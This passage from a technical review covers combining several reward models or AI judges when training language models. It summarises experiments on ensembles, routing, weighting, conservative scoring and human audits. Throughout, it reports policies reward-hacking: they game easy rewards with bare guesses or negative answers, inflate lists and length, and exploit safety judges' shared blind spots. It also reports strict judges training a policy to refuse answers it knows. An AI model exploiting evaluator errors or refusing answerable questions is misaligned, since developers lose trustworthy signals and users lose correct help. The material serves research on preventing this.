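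Coding models of four sizes solved 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points more problems when trained with CorrGRPO than with GRPO, averaged over four benchmarks. CorrGRPO also raised the average tool-calling score of three models by 1.8 to 2.7 points. In one test of agents exposed to malicious instructions, a combined measure of usefulness and security rose from 31.4% to 47.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model, with smaller gains for two other models. Hu and colleagues state that their normalisation does not correct biased or misspecified rewards.

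### Choosing one reward model at a time

Another approach, called routing, selects one reward model for each task or response. This uses less compute than running every reward model, and avoids mixing in scores from models that are poor at the task. In *RLAR* (2026), averaging the scores of more reward models made performance worse, and an AI agent that chose a reward model for each query did better.

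*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) chooses a reward model for each batch with a bandit algorithm, which tries different options and gradually favours those that bring more reward. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy on three reasoning datasets was 2.7 points higher than when all the reward models' scores were combined, and 1.5 points higher than with the best single reward model.

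The bandit receives the policy's training loss as feedback and treats a lower loss as better. The loss is low when the policy clearly prefers the responses that the reward model chose. Nguyen and colleagues take a low loss as a sign that the reward model's rankings are informative and consistent. But a reward model that shares the policy's mistakes could also produce a low loss, so the feedback is closer to a measure of agreement between the two than to an independent check on the reward model.

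*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) describes BayesianRouter, which learns from about 50,000 human-labelled comparisons, before policy training begins, which of four reward models tends to be right on which kinds of response. During training, the router chooses a reward model for each pair of responses and updates its estimates from the training loss. The update is a form of Kalman update with no prediction step, so the estimates' precision only increases and the router responds more and more slowly to changes in the policy.

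Policies trained with BayesianRouter solved 75.7% of problems on the GSM8K maths dataset, compared with 74.5% for the best single reward model and 74.2% for a majority vote of all four. Wu and Lu also checked how often the reward model the router chose agreed with human labels, using 2,939 existing pairs of responses.

| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.6% |
| Router with training feedback only | 85.7% |
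| Best single reward model | 87.7% |
| Router with earlier human labels only | 87.9% |
| Router with both | 88.2% |

Most of the router's advantage over a majority vote came from the human labels. Adding feedback during training improved agreement by only 0.3 points. The pairs came from a fixed dataset rather than from the policy being trained, so the test does not measure whether the router can adapt as optimisation changes the evaluators' errors.

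## What experiments with several evaluators have found

The calculations so far predict that combining evaluators reduces the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by optimising language models against several reward models or judges and separately measuring the quality of the outputs. Their findings mostly agree with the prediction, but few experiments varied the weights.

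### The first ensemble studies

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) were the first to study whether an ensemble, a group of reward models that score together, protects a language model from overoptimisation. They copied the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. They trained five reward models on these choices, varying only the random seed, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score. In some runs they reversed 25% of the gold model's choices to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

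The experiments tested three rules for combining the scores of five reward models: the plain average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two rules are conservative, because they lower a response's score when the reward models disagree about it.

The first test was best-of-K selection with up to 12,500 candidates and reward models of 44 million parameters. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. Neither conservative rule showed any overoptimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

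Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues trained the policy for 3,000 steps with PPO, a standard algorithm. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. With a KL penalty of β = 0.01, they prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as strong (β = 0.2), which lowered the final gold score considerably. The conservative rules still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the policy.

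*Helping or Herding?* reached a less optimistic conclusion. Researchers at Google pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size. They could then compare ensembles of five reward models built from the same pretrained copy with ensembles of five built from different copies. The tasks were to summarise Reddit posts, to act as a helpful assistant, and to write news summaries consistent with the source.

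On held-out comparisons, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate. For the largest summary models, for example, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models with different pretraining picked different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Their agreement on rankings fell further as a policy was trained against one of them, especially when β was small. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was therefore a poor guide to how the reward models would behave under optimisation.

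Ensembles of reward models did better than single reward models, and better still when their members were pretrained separately. In one test, the reward model or ensemble selected the best of K summaries, and a larger reward model then compared the selected summary with one from the reference policy. The larger model scored the selected summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had selected it, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90% for an ensemble with separate pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell while the training score kept rising. This happened most often with single reward models, and with separately pretrained ensembles it happened only at the smallest model size. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the plain average was usually the best or close to it.

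The Google researchers also looked for habits that training had exaggerated, and found five that the ensembles did not prevent:

- The assistant began to answer in lists. About 8% of responses in the human comparison data had this format, but the share rose to about 50% under the ensemble and under three of its five members.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that those summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
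- News summaries trained for consistency became shorter.
- They also contained fewer numbers.

Human labellers slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training amplified both preferences far beyond anything in the data. According to *Helping or Herding?*, the reward models extrapolate in the same way once a policy leaves the range of their training data. They then make the same errors, so a penalty for disagreement has no effect.

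### Why the two studies differ

| | Coste and colleagues | *Helping or Herding?* |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between ensemble members | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning seed or pretraining seed |
| Source of comparisons | Gold model, sometimes with random noise | People, for two of the three tasks |
| Measure of true quality | The same gold model | A larger reward model, a separate AI judge, and counts of particular habits |
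| Most candidates in best-of-K | 12,500 | 64 |
| Reinforcement learning | Tracked quality and KL divergence during training | Trained close to convergence at each β |

The measure of true quality probably matters most. In the study by Coste and colleagues, the same gold model produced the training labels and scored the final responses. If that model overrates lists, both the labels and the final scores will favour them, and the experiment cannot detect the mistake. It can detect only where the reward models differ from the gold model. Many of these differences come from noisy labels and random seeds, so they vary between members and an ensemble can reduce them. Some shared errors were visible even by this measure, because optimising against the conservative rules without a KL penalty still led to overoptimisation.

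The Google researchers found that the amount of overoptimisation measured can depend on the evaluator. Their larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble, so it could make the same mistakes. They therefore also used PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those comparisons, to pick the better response. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's choices showed more overoptimisation than the larger reward model did.

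The kind of noise also differed. Every reward model can learn human labellers' preference for longer responses, but labels reversed at random contain no such shared pattern. The training procedures may have contributed too. *Helping or Herding?* points out that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have the highest score possible at its distance from the reference policy, so the ensemble may have been tested under less optimisation.

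Neither study provides much evidence about covariance weights, because reward models that share a training recipe and differ only by seed should have similar error variances and similar pairwise correlations. Equal weights are then already close to the minimum-variance weights.

### Six rules for combining five judges

Afrin and Shihab's best-of-32 test on school maths problems used a less uniform panel of five reward models: three DeBERTa models of different sizes or versions, one model built on Gemma and one on Mistral. The policy had 360 million parameters. They tested the covariance weights, the plain average and the best single judge, along with the hidden-cause method CARE, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They fitted the weights and other settings on separate problems. They measured true quality by whether the final answer was correct, so the measure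 did not share the judges' errors.

The table converts the published percentages into numbers of problems.

| Rule | Correct answers selected, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Plain average | 12 |
| Covariance weights | 13 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Perfect selection | 44 |

The covariance weights selected a correct answer on one more problem than the plain average did, a difference well within chance. The policy got only 3% of its answers right, so 76 of the 120 problems had no correct answer to select. If the true advantage were one problem in 120 and results varied as much as they did here, a test would need about 3,000 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment therefore does not show that the rules are equally good, and it covers only one task and one weak policy.

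Using more judges had a clearer effect. The average of all five judges selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the selected answers by 0.107 points on a common scale, and the covariance weights reduced this by 0.126. Every other rule overstated the quality of its choices more than the plain average did.

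Another of Afrin and Shihab's tests suggests that using several judges reduces overstatement more than it improves the choice of answer. They replaced one DeBERTa judge with a panel of four judges from three model families, and measured quality with a separate Llama-based reward model. With 32 candidates from the same small policy, the average overstatement fell from 1.19 to 0.80 points, while the selected answer's shortfall from the best available candidate fell only from 1.80 to 1.62. With candidates from a Qwen policy, overstatement fell from 1.27 to 0.69 and the shortfall from 1.72 to 1.45. They tested only one panel of four, so the particular judges may explain part of the change. Errors in the Llama-based model affect both measures.

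### What a policy inherits from its judge

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 reinforcement learning runs to study what a policy learns from an evaluator's mistakes, which selecting from a fixed set of answers cannot show. They trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Each run used 750 training questions and tested the policy on about 750 others. An audit counted an answer as right if it matched the answer key or if Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged it correct when shown the reference answer. Human annotators agreed with the audit on 93% of the items they checked.

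The judges were five open-weight models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. At their default settings they accepted most answers, including many wrong ones, and a policy trained with a lenient judge learned to answer nearly every question. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter, in some runs until they accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. Such strict judges rejected many answers that they rated as probably right. One judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 96% probability and its threshold was about 98%.

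Before training, Llama could name 187 capitals of former states such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. None of the questions about these capitals was in the training set. After training with the strict Qwen judge, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of them, but it still answered questions about present-day capitals. Training had not erased most of these answers, since Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the refused questions when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

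The cause was that the judge had rejected eleven of Llama's twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states in the training set. To confirm this, Yue and Vance replaced the live judge with a fixed copy of another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers.

| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Known former-state capitals refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen |
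|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of two runs. Changing the twelve verdicts raised Llama's refusal rate from 5% to 90% with a less strict copy, which accepted as many answers as the answer key.

The policies also refused to answer more often than their judges rejected right answers. Four strict judges accepted 13% to 45% of right answers about former states, but the Llama policies they trained refused to give 89% to 98% of the capitals they had known. Llama refused most of the capitals that its own judge would have accepted. Accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the problem, because policies trained with random rejections refused about as many known answers, though these were spread across other kinds of question.

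Mistakes about individual answers had much less effect on new questions. In one test, the evaluator rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. The policy memorised those answers for the training questions, but its wrong answers to new questions earned the reward no more often than chance. When the evaluator instead rewarded long wrong answers, about two-thirds of the effect carried over to new questions. When it rejected right answers to particular kinds of question, about four-fifths carried over.

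The error covariance matrix Σ does not capture this distinction. An isolated mistake about one answer adds as much to Σ as an equally large mistake about an answer from a category the judge always doubts, but only the doubt about a category spreads. The twelve decisive answers were also 1.6% of the training questions, so even a large error on them would have barely changed the weights.

### A jury with the same blind spot

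Yue and Vance also trained policies on the majority verdict of all five judges. The majority verdict was better than any single judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one with probability 0.96 for Qwen's answers and 0.90 for Llama's, compared with at most 0.94 and 0.87 for a single judge.

The combined judge still passed on the same blind spot to the policies trained on its verdicts. With its threshold set to accept 35% of answers, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers, and training removed 85% of the category from one policy and 95% from the other. The judges largely rejected the same answers. When one of the four rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. This fits Kohli's estimate that nine judges were worth about two independent ones.

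One advantage of a more accurate jury is that a developer can make it less strict without accepting more wrong answers than a single judge would. At one such setting, the jury rejected two of the twelve answers from one policy and four from the other, while single judges rejected four to eight. Policies trained with judges that rejected two or fewer lost at most 12% of the category, while those trained with judges that rejected four to six lost 5% to 65%. A less strict jury might therefore do much less damage, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with one.

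Weights could also help where the judges differ. When each judge accepted as many answers as the answer key, Llama refused 42% of questions about known former-state capitals after training with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge, but only 3% with Gemma and 7% with OLMo. A combination that favoured Gemma and OLMo might have kept Llama answering most of these questions. Finding such weights would require measuring errors separately for each kind of question. At the strictest setting, Llama refused 91% of these questions with Gemma and 89% with OLMo, so choosing between the judges would have helped little.

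The best alternative that needed neither labels nor a judge used the policy's own earlier answers. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question before training. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". This method scored 0.2 points below the real answer key on a 100-point scale, averaged over both policies and three datasets (95% interval 1.1 below to 0.7 above). The policies refused only 9% and 11% of known former-state capitals. Because the key was fixed before training, the policy could not increase its reward by drifting towards a popular wrong answer. The method did worse when the untrained policy was overconfident, and choosing the right cut-off then required some labelled questions.

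These results come from experiments on short factual questions with a fairly strong KL penalty. Yue and Vance did not establish whether blind spots spread the same way in open-ended writing. Their jury also used votes instead of a weighted sum of scores, though a weighted sum would include any doubt that all the judges shared equally.

### When a small weight is not small enough

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that giving less weight to an easily exploited evaluator can fail. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another that was easier to earn. In one setting the easy reward was for using fewer than 200 tokens, and in the other for giving a negative number as the final answer, though only about 5% of problems had a negative answer. They used no KL penalty. The table shows the percentage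 of held-out problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Reward used in training | Short answers, 1.7B | Short answers, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.0 | 7.6 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 for correctness, 0.1 for the other | 20.2 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 61.6 |
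| Lower of the two rewards | 14.2 | 21.9 | 38.7 | 5.1 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

With equal weights, the models learned to write a bare guess of about nine tokens in the first setting and to make almost every answer negative in the second. A weight of 0.1 on the easy reward prevented this in only one of the four cases. Li and colleagues also tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model with the negative-answer reward. Nearly all answers eventually became negative with every weight, though smaller weights delayed this.

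Part of the explanation is that the easy reward is more certain. Suppose a serious attempt at a problem succeeds with probability ρ and never earns the easy reward, while a guess always earns the easy reward and is never correct. Guessing then has the higher expected reward whenever the easy reward's weight divided by the correctness weight exceeds ρ. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, guessing has the higher expected reward on every problem the model solves less than 11% of the time.

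GRPO can remove the effect of the weight altogether, because it divides each response's lead over the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that none of eight responses is correct and one is short. If the weight on brevity is w, that response earns w and the others earn 0. The average is w/8 and the standard deviation is w√7/8, so the short response's advantage is

(w − w/8) / (w√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.6

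The weight cancels, and training reinforces the short response as strongly as it would reinforce the only correct response in a group.

The same thing can happen with a fused score. If most evaluators give every response in a group the same score, as pass-or-fail checks often do, the remaining evaluator determines the update even if its weight is 1/151. Reward models with continuous scores rarely produce exact ties, but GRPO also magnifies small differences when a group's fused scores are close together. Leaving out the division preserves the effect of the weights, but it did not prevent collapse in the runs with equal weights, where the easy reward still had the higher expected value.

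The defence that Li and colleagues propose, Trust-Anchored Gating, gives credit for the easy reward only when a response also earns a trusted one. With both rewards equal to 0 or 1, the combined reward is

trusted × (1 + λ × other) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer scores 0.5 and a short correct answer scores 1. The models trained this way wrote answers 33% and 44% shorter than models trained only for correctness did, and solved 3 to 5 percentage points fewer problems. In a programming test that also rewarded speed, the smaller model solved 35.5% of problems with the gate, 32.5% when trained only for correctness, and 9.6% with equal weights.

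Li and colleagues choose the trusted reward by training the model briefly on each reward separately and picking the one that moves it least from its starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that a shortcut is usually something the original model almost never does, so adopting it requires a large move. In their tests on the two Qwen models, the easy rewards moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, and the procedure chose correctness every time. They acknowledge that a small move does not guarantee that the reward agrees with true quality. A habit the original model already has, such as writing lists, could become much more common without a large move.

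The experiment also differs from evaluator fusion because correctness and brevity are separate goals, and the researchers designed the easy rewards themselves, whereas fusion combines several estimates of the same quality. This helps explain why taking the lower reward failed here, although taking the lowest score worked well for Coste and colleagues. With the negative-answer reward, for example, a correct positive answer earned nothing under that rule. The gate suits a panel in which one evaluator is an exact check. If all the evaluators are learned reward models, perhaps none deserves that much trust.

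### Covariance weights in reinforcement learning

None of these five studies trained a policy by reinforcement learning against reward models weighted by their error covariance. Afrin and Shihab used covariance weights only to select from existing answers. Their small pilot of preference training labelled responses using the plain average of the judges, and compared training on prompts where the judges disagreed with training on random prompts. Over three pairs of runs, choosing prompts by disagreement raised a separate judge's score by 0.023 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. WAS-PO used correlations during reinforcement learning, but between rewards rather than errors.

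A direct test would need evaluators that differ in accuracy or in how strongly their errors are correlated, because otherwise equal weights are already nearly optimal. Researchers would train the same policy with covariance weights, equal weights and the best single evaluator, then compare true quality at the same KL divergence. They would have to measure quality with exact checks or new human labels, since another reward model could share the panel's errors. The differences might be small. In the earlier two-evaluator calculation, covariance weights and equal weights differed by less than half a point of true quality. The gap would be narrower with more evenly matched evaluators, and two or three training runs could easily miss it.

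## Adding safeguards against shared errors

No choice of weights removes an error that every evaluator makes. A developer can lower the scores of responses that look doubtful, which needs no new labels but works only if there is some sign of the error, such as disagreement between the evaluators. The developer can also obtain information that the evaluators lack, which usually requires new labels.

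### Scores that fall when evaluators disagree

Coste and colleagues tested the plain average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They treat the evaluators' scores s_i as equally likely values of the response's true reward. An imagined adversary then shifts the probabilities to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays β times the KL divergence from the original probabilities. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

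cautious score = −β log E[exp(−s_i/β)]

where E is the average over the evaluators. To reach it, the adversary gives each evaluator a probability proportional to exp(−s_i/β), so low scores count for more. A very large β gives the plain average, and a β near zero gives the minimum. For large β the formula is close to the average minus the variance divided by 2β, and it equals that exactly if the possible rewards are normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the training penalty, though they note that the two could differ.

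Suppose eight of ten evaluators score a suspect response 5 and the other two score it 0. The average score is 4, the minimum is 0 and the variance is 4.

| β | Full formula | Average minus variance/(2β) | Probability on the two low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.80 | 29% |
| 5 | 3.52 | 3.60 | 40% |
| 2 | 2.65 | 3.00 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.00 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −16.00 | Over 99.9% |

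If all ten evaluators give an ordinary response 2.5, it outscores the suspect response when β is below about 1.8 under the full formula, or about 1.3 under the variance rule. Below β = 0.5, the variance rule gives the suspect response a lower score than any evaluator did, and no belief about which evaluators are right could justify that. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of about 71% for five scores. A developer who uses a small β could keep the combined score from falling below the lowest evaluator's score.

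The formula also works with non-negative fusion weights instead of equal shares, and for large β it gives the fused score. But when β is small, an evaluator with a weight of 0.01 can determine the result by scoring a response very low. A negative weight can leave the logarithm undefined.

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) argue that optimising only for the worst case gives mediocre results and depends too much on which reward models are in the set. Their objective mixes the reward from one trusted model with the lowest reward from the set. If we use the plain average as the trusted score and give it a weight of 0.4, the weight in their toy example, the suspect response would get 1.6. In long training runs, their method reached an average accuracy about 4% higher than ordinary training. They also argue that underrating a response does less harm than overrating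 it, because training makes overrated responses more common, while underrated ones only become rarer. However, their reward models are separate output layers on one shared network, so they can easily share errors.

### When caution picks the wrong response

The table compares the rules on four responses, with β = 1.

| Response | Scores | True quality | Average | Minimum | Full formula | Variance rule |
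|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ten give 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Flawed, and two evaluators notice | Eight give 5, two give 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.58 | 2 |
| Good but unusual, and two evaluators misjudge it | Eight give 5, two give 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1.58 | 2 |
| Flawed, and no evaluator notices | Ten give 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The cautious rules reject the flawed response to which two evaluators gave low scores, but they also reject the good response with the same scores. No rule that uses only the scores can tell the two apart. Preferring the ordinary response is right on average only if the low scores are correct in more than half of such cases. A developer can check this with labels. When all ten evaluators miss the flaw, every rule gives the bad response full marks.

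The size of the penalty is also wrong. If ten evaluators have independent errors with a variance of 1, their average has an error variance of 0.1, but the variance rule penalises the average as if its error variance were 1. The rules therefore penalise most heavily where averaging already works well.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared training on one reward model with training on three smaller ones with a variance penalty. They measured how often each policy's responses beat human-written ones, as judged by a stronger model.

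| Task and policy | Before training | One reward model | Three with a variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

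The penalty lowered the win rate on all four summary tests. On general instructions, it prevented most of the damage that a single reward model did, but left the policies about where they started. The three reward models were smaller to keep total capacity similar. This may explain some of the losses, although larger reward models did not help the Pythia 1B policy. Four of the six results with the penalty come from a single run.

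Another safeguard penalises unfamiliar responses, whether or not the evaluators agree. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network on a language model's typical responses to predict a reward model's internal features. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the reward. With 512 candidates per problem, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on school maths, from 8.5% to 10.1% on a harder maths set, and from 1.7% to 11.0% on a set of varied reasoning tasks. On the last two sets, choosing the most familiar response without using the reward model gave even higher accuracy, at 11.9% and 22.1%.

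This method can catch an error that all the evaluators share if it occurs on strange responses, but not a shared preference for lists or length, because those are familiar. The penalty also risks rejecting better responses that are slightly unusual, which is similar to the fault Yu and colleagues criticise in methods that keep the whole distribution of outputs close to the original. Their tests had definite answers and a required format, so a familiar-looking response was more likely to be correct than it might be in creative writing.

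### Keeping conflicting rewards in play

Fusion always returns one number, even when the evaluators strongly disagree. If two evaluators with independent errors of variance 1 score a response 0 and 10, the minimum-variance formula gives 5 with a variance of 0.5, the same result as if both scores had been 5. With scores this far apart, at least one of the assumed variances is almost certainly wrong.

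Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, propose keeping a range of candidate rewards in such cases. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but usually chooses cake, so her words and her choices imply different rewards. Their method, MIRD, simulates an agent pursuing each reward, mixes the agents' behaviour in varying proportions, and works out which rewards would explain each mixture. They prove that an agent following any of the resulting rewards earns at least as much true reward as one following the worse of the original two.

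They tested this in a small simulated kitchen, where flour can become pasta, or dough and then cake or toast. When one reward favours cake and the other toast, the best behaviour is to make dough, which suits both, and then wait for more information. MIRD and its variant MIRD-IF were the least likely to let the stronger reward overwhelm the weaker one, though they sometimes did nothing. MIRD-IF also includes rewards that take some features from one source and some from the other. This makes it more robust when the sources are wrong about different things, but it learns less from their agreement.

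If both sources favour the same bad behaviour, a method that relies on their agreement will favour it too. MIRD would also need a lot of computation outside a toy environment, because each candidate reward requires another round of inference. For language models, a simpler version of the idea is to withhold the training signal when evaluators' scores conflict strongly and send the response to a human.

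### Choosing evaluators that make different mistakes

Evaluators should differ in how they work, even if that means accepting a less accurate one. The earlier panel of four evaluators had mostly shared errors, and their average had an error variance of 0.925. Adding a fifth evaluator of the same kind would reduce this only to 0.92. Instead adding an evaluator with an error variance of 3 but unrelated errors, and giving it a weight of 24%, would reduce it to 0.71.

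An evaluator from another company may still share errors with the existing ones. *Helping or Herding?* found that pretraining reward models separately helped, but that they all still favoured some of the same habits. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models judging together gave a smoother reward than a single one, but in extended training their reward kept rising while accuracy on school maths fell. The policy had apparently found strategies that earned reward from all of them.

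*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured how often safety judges miss the same harmful responses. Its main judge, Jev, is a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that humans had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, confidently passed 15 of those 30, though only about three would be expected if the two models' errors were independent. WildGuard, another open classifier, passed 16 of them.

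Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge does not help with confident mistakes. At a confidence threshold of 0.93, Jev would send 19% of responses to the stronger judge. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would cut the share of harmful responses that Jev confidently misses from 11.2% to 1.9%, but the stronger judge would have to read 63% of all responses.

Another model added as a safeguard might also miss the shared errors. After training policies against Jev, Lee and colleagues found ten responses that Jev had confidently passed but whose final human label was harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one. The sample is small, and the two human annotators never both labelled the same one of these responses harmful, so some may be borderline.

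### Exact checks

An exact check gives information that no learned judge can supply, but training can still fail with a correct reward. In Wang's experiments, rewarding correct answers helped the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, but a 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained only 2.2 points, which is not statistically significant.

The check's code can be wrong. Wang examined 300 answers that a judge had accepted but the answer checker had marked wrong, and found that the checker had misread 17 of them. Checks also miss qualities they do not test, such as whether the explanation is clear. If they cover only some prompts, a policy can still learn the judges' mistakes from the rest. Where a check covers the main requirement, a developer can make passing it a condition for any other reward, as Li and colleagues did, instead of averaging it with the learned scores.

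### Labelling the highest-scoring responses

For open-ended tasks, the best defence is to have people label the current policy's responses, especially those with the highest fused scores. This can find rare flaws before training begins. In the earlier example, a stock phrase appears in 1% of responses, and every evaluator overrates those responses by five points. If quality is normal with a variance of 1 and the other fused errors are normal with a variance of 0.8, about 80% of the top-scoring 1% of responses contain the phrase. A sample of 20 of those top responses would almost certainly include the phrase many times, while 20 random responses have only an 18% chance of including it at all. Finding the top 1% only requires scoring more responses, which takes little compute.

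These labels cannot measure the policy's average bias, because of the optimiser's curse. Even without the phrase, the fused score in the same example is about 1.6 points too high for the top 1%. The developer therefore also needs a random sample.

AI judges are a poor substitute for this audit. In the study by Lee and colleagues, two annotators labelled 200 responses from the end of training. Of the responses that Jev had confidently passed but a second safety model had flagged, they judged only 13% to be harmful (95% interval 5% to 23%). Using AI judges as references therefore overstated the number of confident misses seven- to ninefold.

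Human labels are also imperfect. Agreement between those two annotators, corrected for chance, was only 0.21, where 1 is perfect. Yan and colleagues found that ordinary annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time. Labels also can't reveal errors that the labellers share with the evaluators. A developer should therefore give labellers the time and tools to check claims, and use experts where mistakes are hard to spot.

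Audits have to come early. Wang tracked how often each judge came to accept wrong answers it would originally have rejected. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, this rate reached 30% after 13 to 49 training steps on average. The policies had by then moved 5 to 7 nats from their starting point in one pairing and 14 to 16 in another. These runs had no KL penalty, so other runs may take longer. More accurate judges ended up accepting fewer of these wrong answers, but even the best accepted about half.

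### Limiting optimisation

A larger β reduces every exploited error, including errors nobody has discovered, but it also reduces the real improvement. In the earlier example of a harmful trait that all evaluators overrate, raising β from 1 to 2 turns a loss of true quality into a small gain. The fused score rises at both values, so the developer cannot use it to find the better one.

In one of the summary experiments by Ono and colleagues, true quality peaked about 100 nats from the starting policy and then fell. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the decline, but finding the peak requires an anchor. SignCert-PO, a different method, ended with higher quality than that peak. It gives a response less influence if a small change to the reward model's last layer would move the response's score across the group's average. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings in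 the table above, but it too collapsed with β = 0.001. Because it detects fragile judgements, it may miss an error that all evaluators make confidently.

Early stopping also can improve a policy only if quality rises before it falls. In Wang's 12 pairings, the largest gain at any point was 3.7 percentage points, about one standard error. Stopping early would have limited the damage without producing a better policy.

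### Retraining evaluators on known failures

Once an audit finds a flaw, the developer can add examples of it to the evaluators' training data, but this cannot fix flaws that nobody has found. Retraining on fresh comparisons reduced overoptimisation in experiments by Wolf and colleagues, but it requires new labels and changes the evaluators' errors, so the developer must also re-estimate Σ and the weights.

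A new version of a model may keep the old version's blind spot. When Jev's developer released an update, Lee and colleagues used it to rescore 4,324 existing responses for 14 cents. The new version confidently missed 29 harmful responses on the same test where the old one had missed 30.

### Deciding whether to train on a fused score

The decision should cover a particular combination of evaluators, weights, prompts, starting policy and β, because a change to any of them can expose different errors. Before training, the developer should:

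1. Choose two anchors that work in different ways, and keep both out of the fused score.
2. Estimate Σ on labelled responses, and compare the fused score with equal weights and the best single evaluator on other labelled prompts.
3. Refit the weights if any are negative.
4. Calculate the effective number of evaluators. If it is below about 1.5, new labels or a different kind of evaluator will probably help more than new weights.
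5. Label about 50 of the top-scoring 1% of the reference policy's responses and look for repeated faults.
6. Calculate the biases expected under normal errors, which are wᵀΣw/β for the fused score and (Σw)_j/β for evaluator j.
7. Run a short trial at the planned β and measure the results with both anchors.

The trial matters because benchmark results can improve while the judge misses more harmful responses. Lee and colleagues trained a Llama policy on Jev's verdicts, rounded to safe or harmful. The success rate of attacks in a standard safety test fell from 29% to about 16%. But according to their main reference judge, the rate of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. When they used Jev's probabilities without rounding, this rate fell in all 11 runs, although in most runs these responses made up a larger share of the remaining harm.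 A developer should therefore track undetected failures both as a share of all responses and as a share of all failures.

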